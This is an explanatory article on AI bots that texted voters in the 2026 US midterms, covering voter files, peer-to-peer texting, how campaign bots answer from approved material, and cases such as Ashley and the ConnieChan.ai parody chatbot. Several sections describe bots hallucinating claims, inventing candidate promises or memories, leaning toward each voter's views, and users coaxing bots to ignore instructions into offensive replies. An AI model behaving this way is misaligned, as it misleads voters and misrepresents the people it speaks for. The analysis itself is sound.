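# AI bots that text voters for campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections

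## Campaign texting before AI bots

During the campaign for the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, some candidates and political groups used AI programs called campaign texting bots to answer voters' text messages. Javaid (2026) described the practice in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, published by the public radio network NPR on 12 July. Companies were training bots to write like a particular candidate and to converse with thousands of voters at a time. The bots also recorded what each voter wanted from a representative, and campaigns could use those records to shape later messages. In almost all cases, a person still wrote and sent the first message, and the bot took over once the voter replied.

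By 2026, campaigns had been buying voters' mobile numbers and texting them in bulk for about a decade, and voters had been complaining about it for nearly as long. AI bots could answer voters who texted back, which had previously required people.

### How a campaign finds a number

A campaign starts from a voter file, a database of registered voters with their contact details and voting history. According to Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on these files, commercial firms build them from public records of who has registered and who voted in past elections, then add data from consumer vendors, credit bureaus and political organizations. The files show whether someone voted but not for whom, so the firms use statistical models to give each person one score for likely party and another for the chance of voting in the next election.

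The scores are decent guesses. Pew checked five commercial files against a panel of people it had surveyed. On average, the modeled party matched what people said about themselves 67% of the time, and race matched 79% of the time. Education matched 27% to 66% of the time, depending on the file. Each file located only 50% to 79% of the panelists, and the higher rates probably came from accepting more wrong matches. A text list drawn from a voter file will therefore include people whom the campaign has misjudged and some phone numbers that belong to somebody else. On election day, WWNO's *Why your phone is flooded with political spam texts* (2026) described an investigation into how campaigns use personal data to reach voters, sometimes with messages meant for another person.

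Campaigns choose whom to text by filtering lists of voters. A campaign that wants to raise turnout among its supporters might select everyone with a high party score and a middling turnout score, then drop those without a mobile number. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tired of text spam from political fundraisers?* (2024), campaigns mostly target people already inclined to support them, and they add brokers' data to the profiles, such as hobbies and magazine subscriptions. Some groups use their own models to list likely voters, then buy the matching phone numbers from a data broker.

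Voters can do little about any of this. Leaving a phone number off the registration form does not help, because credit bureaus and some government agencies sell numbers that can be matched to the voter file, as ABC13's *Tired of political texts?* explains. Replying "stop" should end the texts from one campaign, but Drusch (2026) notes in *‘There’s no way to stop them’* that the number stays in the voter file, where other campaigns can find it.

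### Why volunteers pressed send

Mass texting, or broadcast texting, sends one message to a large list of people who have signed up for it. Barack Obama's campaign used it in 2008 to tell supporters that Joe Biden would be the running mate. Peer-to-peer (P2P) texting reaches people who never signed up. A person presses send for each message and can then chat with anyone who answers. Bernie Sanders's 2016 presidential campaign was the first to use P2P texting at scale, according to The Independent.

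Smithsonian Magazine's *How the 2020 Presidential Race Became the ‘Texting Election’* describes how campaign volunteers text voters. A volunteer logs on to a platform from home. The software fills in a template with names, numbers and locations it has pulled from public and private databases. The message greets the voter, names the volunteer and the campaign, gives a link for finding a polling place and offers to answer questions. The volunteer clicks to send this opening text from an ordinary phone number, and the next one comes up. One volunteer reported on Daily Kos that a shift involved anywhere from 100 to 800 opening texts.

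Campaigns had a person click to send each text because of federal law, even though software had already chosen the recipient and filled in the words. The law restricts texts from automatic dialing equipment. The Regulatory Review's *The Rise of the Political Text Message* (2020) recounts a June 2020 ruling by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) that a platform does not count as such equipment if it cannot send anything without a person's action. Campaigns short of volunteers could hire people to do this work, and the San Antonio Report describes call centers where paid staff key in the numbers by hand.

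Volunteers put a lot of work into answering replies. They explained how to register, looked up ballot deadlines, and sent links to events. Daniel Souweine, who ran the Sanders texting program, told Smithsonian Magazine that it asked 100,000 people in seven states to come and knock on doors in Iowa, and that 5 percent said yes. Souweine later founded a texting company, so the story also promotes his business. If his figures are right, 5,000 people each needed a follow-up, in addition to anyone who wrote back with a question or an insult.

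Later programs were far larger. In 2020 the turnout group VoteAmerica texted 11.9 million people in 18 states up to five times each, according to Firestone, Lauv and colleagues in *VoteAmerica’s November 2020 cold SMS program encouraging in-person voting*. At 800 texts a shift, sending each person one text would take nearly 15,000 shifts. If one person in a hundred replied, there would be about 119,000 conversations to handle.

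### Growth and fatigue

Texting was "novel and unproven" in politics before 2018, according to Tech for Campaigns, a nonprofit that helps Democrats with digital marketing. It did well in that year's midterms, and campaigns relied on it heavily in 2020, both because the pandemic made door-knocking unsafe and because the older channels were already failing. Josh Justice, who runs the P2P platform Peerly, told Javaid that phone banks shrank as landlines died out and that people had grown wary of opening the door to strangers.

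Accounts differ on why political actors moved away from social media. For Justice, the problem was that platforms own the relationship between candidates and voters, and their algorithms determine who sees what. Researchers at the University of Texas, whose work VICE reported in 2020, thought political actors moved to private channels, where nobody was checking, to avoid the platforms' new crackdown on misinformation. Both explanations could be true, for different senders.

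Low prices also drew campaigns to texting. ABC13 estimated that a campaign could text a voter four or five times for the cost of one piece of mail. Michael Kang, a scholar of campaign finance, told KPBS (2024) that at such prices texting is worthwhile for a campaign even if most recipients ignore the message.

There is no official count of political texts, and the usual figures come from companies that sell spam-blocking software. The Trump campaign said it would send more than a billion texts in 2020, MPR News' *Getting lots of political messages on your phone?* (2020) reported. Robokiller, one of the spam-blocking companies, estimated that all senders sent 15 billion in 2022, or about 50 for every phone in the country. That was 158% more than in 2021, according to Axios' *Why political campaigns won't stop texting you* (2024), though 2021 is a low baseline because it had no federal general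 election. Political phone calls fell by 57% over the same period. Robokiller attributed the rise in texts to peer-to-peer (P2P) texting, since messages from short codes, the abbreviated numbers that mass texters use, had dropped by 82%.

In 2024 the head of YouMail, another blocking company, told KPBS that there might be a billion political texts a week before the election. *Political texts are surging in 2026* (Mesmer, 2026) put that year's total in the "tens of billions" by early October. This estimate is too imprecise to compare with the 2022 figure, but it also suggests an increase.

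In 2020, 56% of adult citizens told Pew Research Center that a campaign had texted them. In 2024, Verasight's *Most Americans contacted by campaigns were reached by text or email* found that 53% of respondents had heard from a campaign by text or email, 22% by phone and 10% at the door. The two surveys asked different questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the billions of extra texts went largely to people who were already getting them.

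Before the 2024 election, Woodward, Amy and Cooper (2024), in *Ping! Americans are getting showered ‘all day, every day’*, talked to voters at rallies for both presidential candidates. One Harris supporter in Georgia got a dozen or so texts a day and had come to treat them as background noise. Others deleted them unread. A Harris volunteer, however, said that texts arrived every 30 minutes and that she answered every one. Many of the messages were written as if they came from a celebrity or the candidate (one began "Hi Chris, it's Kamala Harris" and asked for $40), so campaigns were texting in candidates' names before they used bots. Jessica Alter, a co-founder of Tech for Campaigns, told Javaid in 2026 that the data showed texting had worked until campaigns overused it.

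### What a language model changes

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text, much of it from the internet, to predict what comes next in a passage, one word or part of a word at a time. To answer a message, the model takes in the conversation so far and any instructions from its operator, then generates a continuation. Nobody has to foresee the question or write the answer beforehand. Earlier automated systems relied on menus and canned responses, and couldn't answer voters who asked about anything else.

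With an LLM, the number of conversations a campaign can hold no longer depends on how many people it has on hand. A volunteer can keep up only a few exchanges at once, and only for a limited time, while an operator can run an LLM on thousands in parallel at any hour. VoteAmerica's hypothetical 119,000 conversations would be an ordinary load. The operator pays for computing instead of recruiting and training helpers. Tom Carroll, who heads the texting company Convos and has a commercial interest in its bots, told Javaid that they reply within 30 seconds in any language. No volunteer team could promise anything close to that.

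The labor limit also had a benefit, because a candidate without money to hire stand-ins needed a fair number of willing supporters to hold that many conversations. In *How AI Is Transforming the Way Political Campaigns Work*, Sifry (2024) worried that a rich candidate with no base could buy a large number of AI callers, and that campaigns with real volunteers might stop recruiting them. Sifry also acknowledged that AI might instead free volunteers to knock on doors.

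### Ashley, the phone bot

Campaigns first tried automated conversation by phone. In December 2023 Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for Congress in the Pennsylvania district around Harrisburg, announced that a bot named Ashley was calling voters for the campaign. Civox, a London startup, made the bot. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* names Daniels as the first candidate to use a conversational AI robocaller.

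Unlike an ordinary robocall, which plays a recording, Ashley composed each answer during the call. It used a combination of more than 20 AI models, which Civox declined to name, and voters' profiles to steer the conversation toward issues they cared about. It could speak over 20 languages, which appealed to the campaign because many refugees live in the district. Civox gave the bot a machine-like voice because people in its own tests preferred that to more realistic ones, and had it disclose that it was an AI. Ashley had completed more than 1,000 calls to likely Democratic primary voters by the time of the announcement, according to an Associated Press report carried by iNFOnews. *Meet Ashley, the world’s first AI political campaign caller* (2023), a Reuters report carried by the Inquirer, says Ashley called thousands of voters over one weekend. Both can be true if many people hung up or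 never answered.

In a demonstration the Associated Press described, Ashley gave Daniels's positions on health care and education clearly and correctly. It also handled pointed questions about election integrity and about Scott Perry, the Republican who held the seat, with pauses of only a few seconds. When the conversation turned to snacks, it described Cheetos as "known for being both delicious and health-conscious."

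This is a hallucination, the usual term for a false statement that an LLM produces as fluently as a true one. The model generates plausible text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the text is accurate. Ilya Mouzykantskii, the head of Civox, called the mistake unrepresentative and said that the company had tested Ashley far more on politics than on nutrition. That defense is partly reasonable, and a false claim about a cheese snack does a candidate little harm. But in an open conversation the voter picks the subject, and no company can test every subject. One demonstration is also too little evidence to estimate how often such errors came up in the real calls.

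A spokesperson for Daniels said that some voters talked to the bot at length, while many gave one-word answers, as they might to a bank's phone system. One 63-year-old who took a call told Reuters that he could tell at once it was not a human, and liked that there was no attempt to fool him.

Mouzykantskii expected to be making tens of thousands of calls a day by the end of 2023. But in February 2024, the FCC outlawed robocalls with AI-generated voices after calls faking Joe Biden's voice went out to New Hampshire voters, as Fortune (2024) reported. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Civox Ashley* entry now lists the project as "put to rest." Texting suits a bot better in some ways, because rules about synthetic voices don't apply to it and a delay that sounds odd on the phone is normal between texts. False answers remained a worry in 2026. Nathan Rifkin, who helps run the progressive texting company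 Scale to Win, told Javaid they were one reason the risks of using generative AI outweighed the benefits.

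## How a text conversation with a campaign bot works

A campaign texting bot is mostly ordinary messaging software, with an LLM that writes the replies. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, published four days before the election, described the bots as LLMs given campaign-approved material and instructions on how to engage voters. Vendors are fairly open about the bots' inputs and outputs but say much less about the steps between, so some of those steps have to be inferred from how messaging assistants work in other industries.

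### Loading the knowledge base

The campaign first supplies approved material, which forms the bot's knowledge base. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* lists candidate biographies, platforms, policies and event information as the material clients give Convos, which launched as PubSent. IONCandidate, a competing product from the AI company aKillion and the texting company Subtext, draws on the campaign's official platform, voting record and approved messaging, according to Subtext. The knowledge base is meant to provide accurate, controlled information and consistent messages, according to the notes to a podcast interview with Convos's chief executive, Tom Carroll, Digital Politics with Karen Jagoda's *Using AI-Powered Text Messaging Platform to Scale Interactive Voter Engagement* (2026).

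Ana Ruiz, an invented candidate for Congress, is running mainly on a promise to reopen a county hospital. Her staff upload a biography, a two-page health plan, her voting record in the state legislature and a list of town halls. Gaps and errors in these files can cause the bot's later mistakes. If the health plan doesn't explain how to pay for the hospital, the bot has no approved answer to the most obvious question about it. If a town hall moves and nobody updates the list, the bot will send people to the wrong building. Deseret News reported that the material for a Convos bot in Wisconsin included election details that voters asked about, which may mean that the company filled gaps as questions came in.

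Questions about how to vote are harder to answer than questions about policy, because the answer often depends on the voter's address and can change late. States United's *Intelligence Gaps* tested how well general AI platforms such as ChatGPT handled routine questions about registration, voting locations and dates. It found that the platforms often relied on crowdsourced websites and gave incomplete answers. A bot that uses only the campaign's own files avoids those websites, but its answers could be even less complete. The safest polling-place information to put in the bot's knowledge base is a link to the state's official lookup page.

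General AI tools were getting better at answering voters' questions. A year earlier, Velez, a researcher interviewed by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), would have advised voters to use an ordinary internet search instead. By the 2026 campaign, a wrong answer was probably more likely to come from an incomplete or outdated knowledge base than from a model misstating a document it was given.

### What vendors mean by "training"

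According to Campaigns & Elections, Convos uses a client's information "to train an AI agent." Subtext describes a persona "trained on" the campaign's platform, and Aaron Sheeks, who heads aKillion, told Javaid that campaigns get a "trained AI employee." "Train" could refer to any of three quite different operations.

The simplest way to control what a campaign bot says is to give the model written instructions. The operator writes about a page of them, telling the bot, for example, to keep replies under three sentences, answer only from the approved material, and avoid discussing the opponent's family. The software puts these instructions ahead of every conversation. This method is quick and cheap because the model itself does not change, and new instructions take effect with the next message. However, a model follows its instructions most of the time, but not always.

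Another method is to have the system look up approved documents. Software cuts them into short passages and converts each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the voter's question in the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and gives them to the model along with the question. If the campaign edits a document, the next answer can reflect the edit. A small campaign may not need the search. Fifty pages come to perhaps 25,000 words, and current LLMs can take in far more than that at once, so the operator could include the whole file with every question.

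Fine-tuning, which means training the model further, changes the model itself. Engineers collect example exchanges, often hundreds or thousands, and adjust the model's internal numbers until its output looks more like the examples. This works well for style, such as a candidate's favorite phrases. It works poorly for storing facts, because the model can get them wrong and nobody can edit them directly afterwards. If Ruiz dropped a policy, a fine-tuned model might keep writing texts that promised it until someone trained it again.

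There is reasonable evidence that the bots use instructions and supplied documents, and CBS News describes both for these bots in general. The podcast notes refer to a knowledge base for Convos. MFStrategies' *The Impact*, a newsletter from a Democratic consulting firm that partnered with the company, says the bots answer from the client's approved talking points. Neither source says whether the software searches the material or gives the model all of it. The only evidence for fine-tuning is the word "trained," which is weak evidence because vendors use it loosely. Few campaigns would have thousands of good text conversations to train on. IONCandidate could have fine-tuned its persona on a candidate's speeches, but written instructions and a few samples would also produce a passable imitation.

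### The claim that Convos is different

Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group called Defend Our Courts used a Convos bot to text voters in support of the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, who won. In Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), Carroll said that chatbots such as Gemini and ChatGPT use LLMs to create new content, while Convos relies solely on data from Defend Our Courts. CBS News, however, describes campaign bots as running on the same kind of technology as Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT.

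Taken literally, Carroll's distinction is hard to reconcile with what Convos sells. A model trained only on one group's file about one judge could not learn to write English, let alone answer open questions in any language. A bot that picked from canned answers could rely on the client's data alone, but it could not hold the open conversations Carroll advertises, so the Convos bot is almost certainly built on a general-purpose LLM.

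The narrower claim that the facts in the bot's replies are supposed to come from the client is plausible. This restriction helps because a model makes fewer things up when it is given the right passage. But the model still has everything it learned in its original training, and only an instruction, perhaps with a check afterwards, keeps that out of the replies. The model also words each reply afresh, so it can turn a statement in the client's file that Ruiz "supports reopening" the hospital into a text that Ruiz "will reopen" it.

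A bot that relies on its client's data can still give one-sided answers. Defend Our Courts, which wanted Taylor to win, supplied the material and aimed the texts at voters it had identified as undecided. It described the bot as a way to help them "make an informed decision." Even if the bot repeated this material accurately, its answers would omit whatever the group had left out.

### The list and the opening text

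The campaign draws its list from the voter file, as it would for any mass text. Say the Ruiz campaign picks 40,000 people in the county whose party scores fall in the middle. Wrong numbers do more harm here than in a one-way program, because if a stranger replies, the system may record the stranger's opinions under the voter's name.

Someone on the campaign then writes the opening text. Convos advises clients to keep it to a sentence, an introduction and a question, and Carroll told Javaid that the era of the long political text was over. The Wisconsin text asked whether the voter had any questions about Taylor's record, introduced a virtual assistant and ended with "Just reply." In the invented example, the Ruiz campaign's text reads, "Hi Dana, I'm the virtual assistant for Ana Ruiz's campaign. What worries you most about health care around here?"

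The first text includes no link or request for money. Missey (2026) argues in *AI Is Changing What Campaigns Should Expect From Voter Outreach* that a request to donate or volunteer works better after a few exchanges. That seems reasonable, though Andrew Missey is Convos's chief technology officer and gives no figures for it. His main example, a text to 100,000 people that brings 20,000 replies, also looks generous, since just over 10,000 of more than 1.1 million people replied in Wisconsin.

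Accounts differ on who sends this first message. Javaid reports that a person nearly always sends it, while Campaigns & Elections reports that Convos's agent sends the "starter texts" itself. The difference may just be loose wording, but who sends the message matters under the federal rules on autodialers.

### From the voter's reply to the bot's answer

Suppose Dana, also invented, writes back: "hospital closed, its 50 min to the ER now. whats she gonna do about it." The texting provider receives the message and passes it to the AI software. For IONCandidate, two companies supply these parts, Subtext the texting and aKillion the AI, according to Mitchell (2026), in *aKillion & Subtext launch AI texting tool for campaigns*.

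The software adds Dana's message to the conversation so far and sends the whole conversation to the model. It does this for every reply because an LLM does not retain anything from one reply to the next. Each reply is therefore a separate computing job, which lets the operator run many conversations at once.

A sensible system checks each reply for an opt-out before doing anything else. A simple word filter will catch STOP, but *Campaign texting now routine; managing responses is not* (Carroll, 2026) points out that opt-outs come in many other forms. Convos says its system can recognize these from context. Such software has to work out that "lose my number" is a request to stop and that "I'm done with politicians who close hospitals" is probably the start of a conversation. It will sometimes miss a real opt-out and sometimes mistake another message for one. Missing a real opt-out is worse,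 because it pesters someone who asked to be left alone and may break federal law, so the software should stop texting when in doubt.

Even if a bot recognizes a voter's request to stop, the texts may continue, because campaigns often use several vendors and phone numbers. Carroll describes voters who tell one number to stop and then get texts from another number for the same campaign. Fixing this requires the vendors to share a list of people who have opted out, however good the language model is.

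Dana hasn't opted out, so the system searches for relevant material and finds the passage on reopening the emergency room. A search can return the wrong passage. If Dana had asked about "the clinic," the search might have returned Ruiz's position on abortion, and the model would then have written a fluent answer on the wrong topic.

The model now has the operator's instructions, the passage from the health plan and Dana's message. It drafts this reply: "That's a long drive in an emergency. Ana's plan would reopen the ER at the county hospital. Have you or your family needed it since it closed?" The closing question keeps the conversation going and collects more information about Dana.

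The software can check the draft before it goes out. A basic check looks for banned words and excessive length. A more thorough one has a second model compare each claim with the approved passage and reject anything the passage does not support. That would catch "will reopen" if the plan said only "supports reopening," though the second model can miss errors too. Subtext's announcement and Campaigns & Elections' account of Convos describe no such check on the wording of replies. Both refer to material that the campaign supplies or approves beforehand, which does not mean that the campaign approves each text a model writes from it.

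A person is unlikely to read the draft before it is sent. Subtext advertises that IONCandidate needs no manual oversight, and Carroll's figure of 30 seconds for a Convos reply leaves little time for anyone to intervene. That figure is believable because a current LLM can write a couple of sentences in a few seconds, which leaves time to search the knowledge base and run an automatic check.

The promise to answer in "any language" is harder to keep. LLMs can answer well in Spanish from English documents without a separate translation step, but they are less reliable in languages with little written text to learn from. The campaign has also approved only the English version. If nobody on Ruiz's staff reads Vietnamese, the campaign won't notice when a Vietnamese reply presents a goal as a guarantee.

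### Follow-up questions and hand-offs

Dana next texts "who pays for it." The question is unclear without the earlier messages, so the software sends those messages again. Vonage, which sells messaging assistants to businesses, advertises that its assistants can also keep track of context through clarifications and digressions.

The bot's file on Ruiz's health plan has no information about its cost. A well-designed bot would tell Dana that it doesn't have that information and offer to ask the staff. A worse one would make up something a typical candidate might say, such as "without raising taxes." Dana would then have a promise in writing from the campaign that Ruiz never made. A bot is most likely to make something up when the answer to a voter's reasonable question isn't in its file.

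Dana then writes that her husband has lost his insurance during cancer treatment, and asks what to do. This message should go to a person. IONCandidate routes sensitive or complex conversations to a human staffer, according to Subtext. Convos tags every reply and shows the campaign who needs a human follow-up, according to MFStrategies. That sounds more like a list for staff to work through later than a live transfer. Carroll's *Political SMS Solved Scale. But Not Replies*, in Campaigns & Elections, notes that some replies raise safety or compliance concerns and that campaigns need to decide beforehand who handles them and how fast.

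Subtext promises both to hand off conversations to staff and to require no manual oversight. The two promises are compatible only if "oversight" means reading every message, because somebody still has to be available to take over a conversation. If one in 50 of the roughly 10,000 conversations in Wisconsin had needed a person, staff would have had 200 to handle in under three weeks, many of them probably in the last few days. The software can also fail to detect that a message is serious, or flag it at midnight when nobody is working. If a staff member does take over, Dana cannot know unless the staff member tells her.

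Carroll told Deseret News that anyone who got a Convos text could text the number again at any time for the rest of the campaign. The knowledge base therefore has to stay current until the polls close.

Long conversations are also harder to control. Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector Political, told Javaid that 10% to 20% of the people who replied to the firm's texts continued for 10 or more messages, and that some talked to the bot for hours. Each message gives a bored or hostile voter another chance to get the bot to stray from its instructions. Rifkin, of Scale to Win, warned that people can get chatbots to say "pretty horrific things."

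### How the three products compare

Convos encourages campaigns to disclose in the opening text that the message comes from an AI agent, while IONCandidate answers in the candidate's voice. This is the most visible difference between the two products, but it may be small technically, because an operator can turn an assistant into a candidate persona by rewriting its instructions. Both products could run on the same underlying model.

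Subtext also builds its product around voters who text in, and it adds each exchange to the individual's voter file. Javaid describes aKillion as a platform on which clients run their own LLMs or bots. Convos also appears to use LLMs or bots, judging by what the product can do.

Vector Political is the hardest to describe. It focuses on texting with generative AI, calls its bots agents, and presents them as a way for campaigns to listen to voters on a large scale. Santalucia told Javaid how many people replied and how long they stayed, but not what material the bots answer from or when a person steps in. Santalucia said clients were reluctant to talk because some candidates did not want to share their "secret sauce" and it was unclear how the public would respond to the tool.

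## Bots that write in the candidate's voice

A campaign that sets up a texting bot has to decide whom voters will think they are texting. The bot can write as an assistant (a "labeled assistant"), as the candidate with a notice that it is an AI (a "disclosed persona"), or as the candidate with no notice (an "undisclosed persona").

In 2026 a political group texted more than a million people using an assistant labeled as AI, and at least one candidate put a bot on a website that wrote in the candidate's voice and disclosed that it was AI. Critics worried most about bots that write as the candidate without disclosing that they are AI. No published report appears to show a campaign texting voters with such a bot, though one vendor sold a product that could work that way, and a candidate in Kentucky came close to the practice by mailing AI-written letters.

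### From "virtual assistant" to "I'm not Clark"

The best-documented labeled assistant is the Convos bot that texted Wisconsin voters about Chris Taylor. The message that Wisconsin Public Radio published referred to Taylor in the third person and introduced "a virtual assistant," so voters would not have thought Taylor was writing. "I'm an AI" would have been clearer, because people who do office work remotely also call themselves virtual assistants, and some voters could have taken the bot for a person.

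Convos encourages its clients to disclose that they use AI but does not seem to require it. Andrew Missey, its chief technology officer, told Campaigns & Elections that some people have longer conversations when they know they are texting an AI. Missey called this anecdotal, and the claim benefits his company, which sells AI agents. If it is true, campaigns lose little by telling voters they are texting an AI.

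The campaign of Clark Dean, a businessman who ran in the Republican primary for governor of Georgia, launched an AI persona called the "Dean Machine" on 16 April. It is a chatbot on the campaign's website, not a texting bot. In its press release, PR Newswire's *Georgia Gubernatorial Candidate Clark Dean Launches “Dean Machine”* (2026), the campaign promised answers based on Dean's "actual words" and clear notices that the tool was an AI. The chatbot's greeting, which appears on the campaign site below Clark Dean for Governor's *Their Voice, Your Vote*, introduces "an AI Persona" and adds "I'm not Clark." It also refers to Dean as "he," which makes the chatbot closer to an assistant than the campaign's description suggests.

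During the 2024 presidential primaries, a political action committee backing Dean Phillips released Dean.Bot, which lasted only a few days. According to GZERO Media (2024), the bot disclosed that it was an AI but let voters talk to it as if it were Phillips.

IONCandidate, which answers in the candidate's voice, is harder to classify. Subtext did not say in its launch announcement whether voters are told that an AI is writing. A client could include a notice in the opening text, which would make the bot a disclosed persona, or leave it out. At least one campaign had used the product by June. An unnamed adviser to another told Mitchell that it ensured "the candidate's voice is heard across the district" while the AI handled "frontline engagement." The adviser was describing texts written in the candidate's voice without the candidate's involvement, but the remarks do not show that the campaign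 hid the AI.

The clearest undisclosed case in 2026 involved mailed letters. Government Technology's *Congressional Candidate Uses AI to Write to Thousands* reports that David Kloiber, a Democrat running for Congress in Kentucky, sent tens of thousands of letters that an AI app had written in his voice. Each carried his signature and mentioned details such as the voter's work or neighborhood. Kloiber and Tom Szczygielski, the friend who helped build the app, discussed adding a notice about the AI and decided against it.

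### Building a persona

A bot that writes as the candidate needs the same information as any other campaign bot, plus examples of how the candidate talks. For IONCandidate, that information is the platform, voting record and approved messages. Kloiber's app used large amounts of the candidate's writing and speech. According to Deseret News (2026), Convos bots also draw on past remarks, so a bot can use a candidate's speeches without writing as the candidate.

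The candidate's platform gives the bot positions, and approved messages give it phrases that staff have already checked. Speeches show whether the candidate tells jokes or uses long words, although an old speech may also contain a position the candidate has since dropped. The operator then adds rules on tone. For Ana Ruiz, the invented candidate with the hospital plan, the operator might tell the bot to write as Ana, use short sentences, avoid sarcasm, and never attack an opponent's family.

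A voting record is of limited use because it shows how a legislator voted but not why. Suppose Ruiz voted against a budget that included money for rural clinics because the same bill raised a tax on groceries. A voter texts, "why did you vote against the clinics." The persona includes the vote and the health plan but nothing that connects them, so the model may give a wrong reason that sounds like Ruiz. Staff could write an explanation for every vote likely to come up, but a legislator may cast hundreds in a session. A newcomer to politics has no voting record. Dean's official biography lists no elected office, so the Dean Machine had to rely on what the candidate promised and believed.

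Writing as "I" also makes it harder for a bot to respond to questions about the candidate's life that it can't answer. If Dana, the invented voter, asks whether Ruiz has ever had to wait for an ambulance, an assistant can say that it doesn't know, but a persona has to break character, dodge the question or invent a memory. Language models are good at inventing memories that fit the conversation. The bot might write, "My mother waited forty minutes for one," and Ruiz might later have to explain that this never happened. A sensible rule would limit the persona to experiences in the approved biography, but no biography covers everything a voter might ask.

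A bot writing as Ruiz can mislead voters even when it says it has no answer. "I haven't taken a position on that" is a factual claim about Ruiz, and it is false if Ruiz took a position last week and nobody updated the file. "I'll have someone on my staff get back to you" is safer, as long as someone follows up.

### False answers and promises nobody made

A bot called DonBot made that kind of mistake in 2024. An opponent of Don Beyer, a Virginia congressman, built it as an AI stand-in because Beyer would not debate. Reuters tested it, and Gizmodo reported that most of its policy answers were straightforward but that it said Beyer had endorsed nobody for president, when he had endorsed Kamala Harris. One likely cause is a missing document, since a model that finds no mention of an endorsement can easily conclude that there wasn't one.

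Mistakes about how to vote could do more damage, because a voter who gets the wrong deadline may not be able to vote. The best recent figures are for general-purpose AI tools, not campaign bots. McQue (2026) reported on a Dewey Square Group study of seven of these tools, run for a nonprofit, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. In October, 13.9% of the tools' answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong, according to a summary of the story, Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example into turning up on the wrong day. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

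A campaign bot that keeps to its approved material should be more accurate than this. But if the material does not cover a question and the model falls back on its training, its error rate could be similar or worse, because a texting bot may not be able to search the web. The results also varied widely by product. Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information about one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten. A campaign buying a texting bot would want to know which model it runs on, but Subtext's announcement does not name one.

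Promises are a particular risk for a persona because it writes as "I". If it texts Dana "I will reopen the hospital", it has made a promise under Ruiz's name that Dana can keep a copy of, whereas an assistant that writes "Ana will reopen the hospital" has misreported Ruiz's plan. No published report from 2026 appears to document a campaign texting bot making up a promise like this.

Kloiber's letters suggest that campaigns can reduce the danger by limiting the app to the candidate's actual plans. The app matched each voter with one of a handful of bills that Kloiber planned to file, so it had little need to make up policy. It had much more freedom with personal details, where the errors appeared. Mike McKinley, a voter who was supporting a rival, posted on Facebook that the letter had thanked his wife for her work as a nurse, which she had never been. The app had gathered details from voter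 files and the web, so the mistake may have come from bad data rather than from the language model.

Kloiber had written the app a code of conduct that emphasized truthfulness, and said it could be told to check letters for hallucinations. Understandably, neither Kloiber nor Szczygielski read every letter, since reading 30,000 letters at a minute each would take 500 hours. A campaign can check a sample of letters before they go out and stop the mailing if it finds too many mistakes, but a texting bot sends each reply seconds after writing it.

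A bot can also give different voters different answers. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same question can produce "I support a tax credit" in one conversation and "I'd look at a tax credit" in another. Models also tend to lean toward the views of the person they are talking to. If one voter texts Ruiz's persona that taxes are killing small businesses and another texts that the rich should pay for the hospital, each may get a sympathetic answer, and the two answers may conflict. Politicians have always done this too, but they generally do it knowingly. Before launch, a campaign could test for the problem by sending its bot the same question in 50 different wordings. After launch, outsiders would have difficulty spotting it because each voter sees only one conversation. There appear to be no reports of it from 2026.

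The lack of documented failures is weak evidence that the texting bots worked well. The conversations were private, and vendors told Javaid that many clients did not want publicity. If one in 200 replies contained a false statement, 10,000 conversations with four replies each would produce 200 such replies, and reporters might never see one.

### When users provoke the bot

Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win worried that bots would give false answers and that people would lead them into saying something horrific. He told Javaid that the result could be ugly "if that's in the voice of the candidate." A user might ask a string of loaded questions, propose a game of make-believe, or tell the bot to ignore its instructions. Most attempts will fail against a current model, but the user can keep trying until one works and then take a screenshot. If the bot writes as the candidate rather than as an assistant,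 an offensive reply looks like something the candidate said instead of a software failure, especially if the user crops out the question.

The nearest real case in 2026 was a website chatbot that imitated a candidate without consent. In August, Scott Wiener, a California state senator running for Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress, launched ConnieChan.ai, which posed as his opponent Connie Chan. His campaign presented it as a parody. *Scott Wiener Campaign Launches Connie Chan AI Chatbot* (Barmann, 2026) described suggested prompts such as "Blocking Housing" and a reply about public transit that began, "I do love a good delay."

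The bot ran on Anthropic's model Claude and took more than 5,000 questions in 27 hours, according to Axios' *Scott Wiener's AI chatbot controversy, explained* (2026). That is about three a minute, too many for anyone to check each answer before it was sent. Critics said some replies played on stereotypes, with remarks about the accent and citizenship of Chan, who emigrated from Hong Kong as a teenager. Wiener accused Chan's staff of bombarding the bot with malicious questions to provoke such replies. Chan denied that the campaign had organized this.

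Wiener's campaign also said that the bot had rejected those attempts. If it rejected all of them, the replies that offended people must have been answers to ordinary questions, which would be worse for the campaign. Critics may instead have objected mainly to the idea of a politician putting words in the mouth of an immigrant woman. A full log of the conversations would resolve much of this uncertainty.

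Prominent Democrats, including Pelosi, condemned the bot. Several people thought Wiener's best option was to scrap it, and he did so that Friday (Waldron, 2026, *‘Apologize and take it down’*). The statement conceded that the campaign had "clearly missed the mark" (Maxwell, 2026, *Scott Wiener Removes Connie Chan Chatbot After Backlash From Pelosi, Other Democrats*). Some of Wiener's supporters called the affair "fake outrage" (Barmann, 2026, *Group of SF Democratic Women Rally to Support Scott Wiener*). The OECD's AI incident monitor lists the case (OECD, 2026, *AI Chatbot in San Francisco Congressional Race Sparks Racism and Sexism Backlash*), but an AI wrote the explanation, so the entry adds little to the news reports.

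The case is only partly a guide to texting bots. Wiener's campaign designed the bot to mock Chan, whereas a campaign would instruct a bot speaking as its own candidate to be polite and flattering. A public website advertised on billboards also attracts more troublemakers than a phone number. But anyone who gets a campaign's text can pass the number on, and the campaign will probably not know who is writing. The case also shows that a campaign can lose control of the story within days, even when nobody agrees on what the bot wrote or why.

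### Does the candidate's consent settle it?

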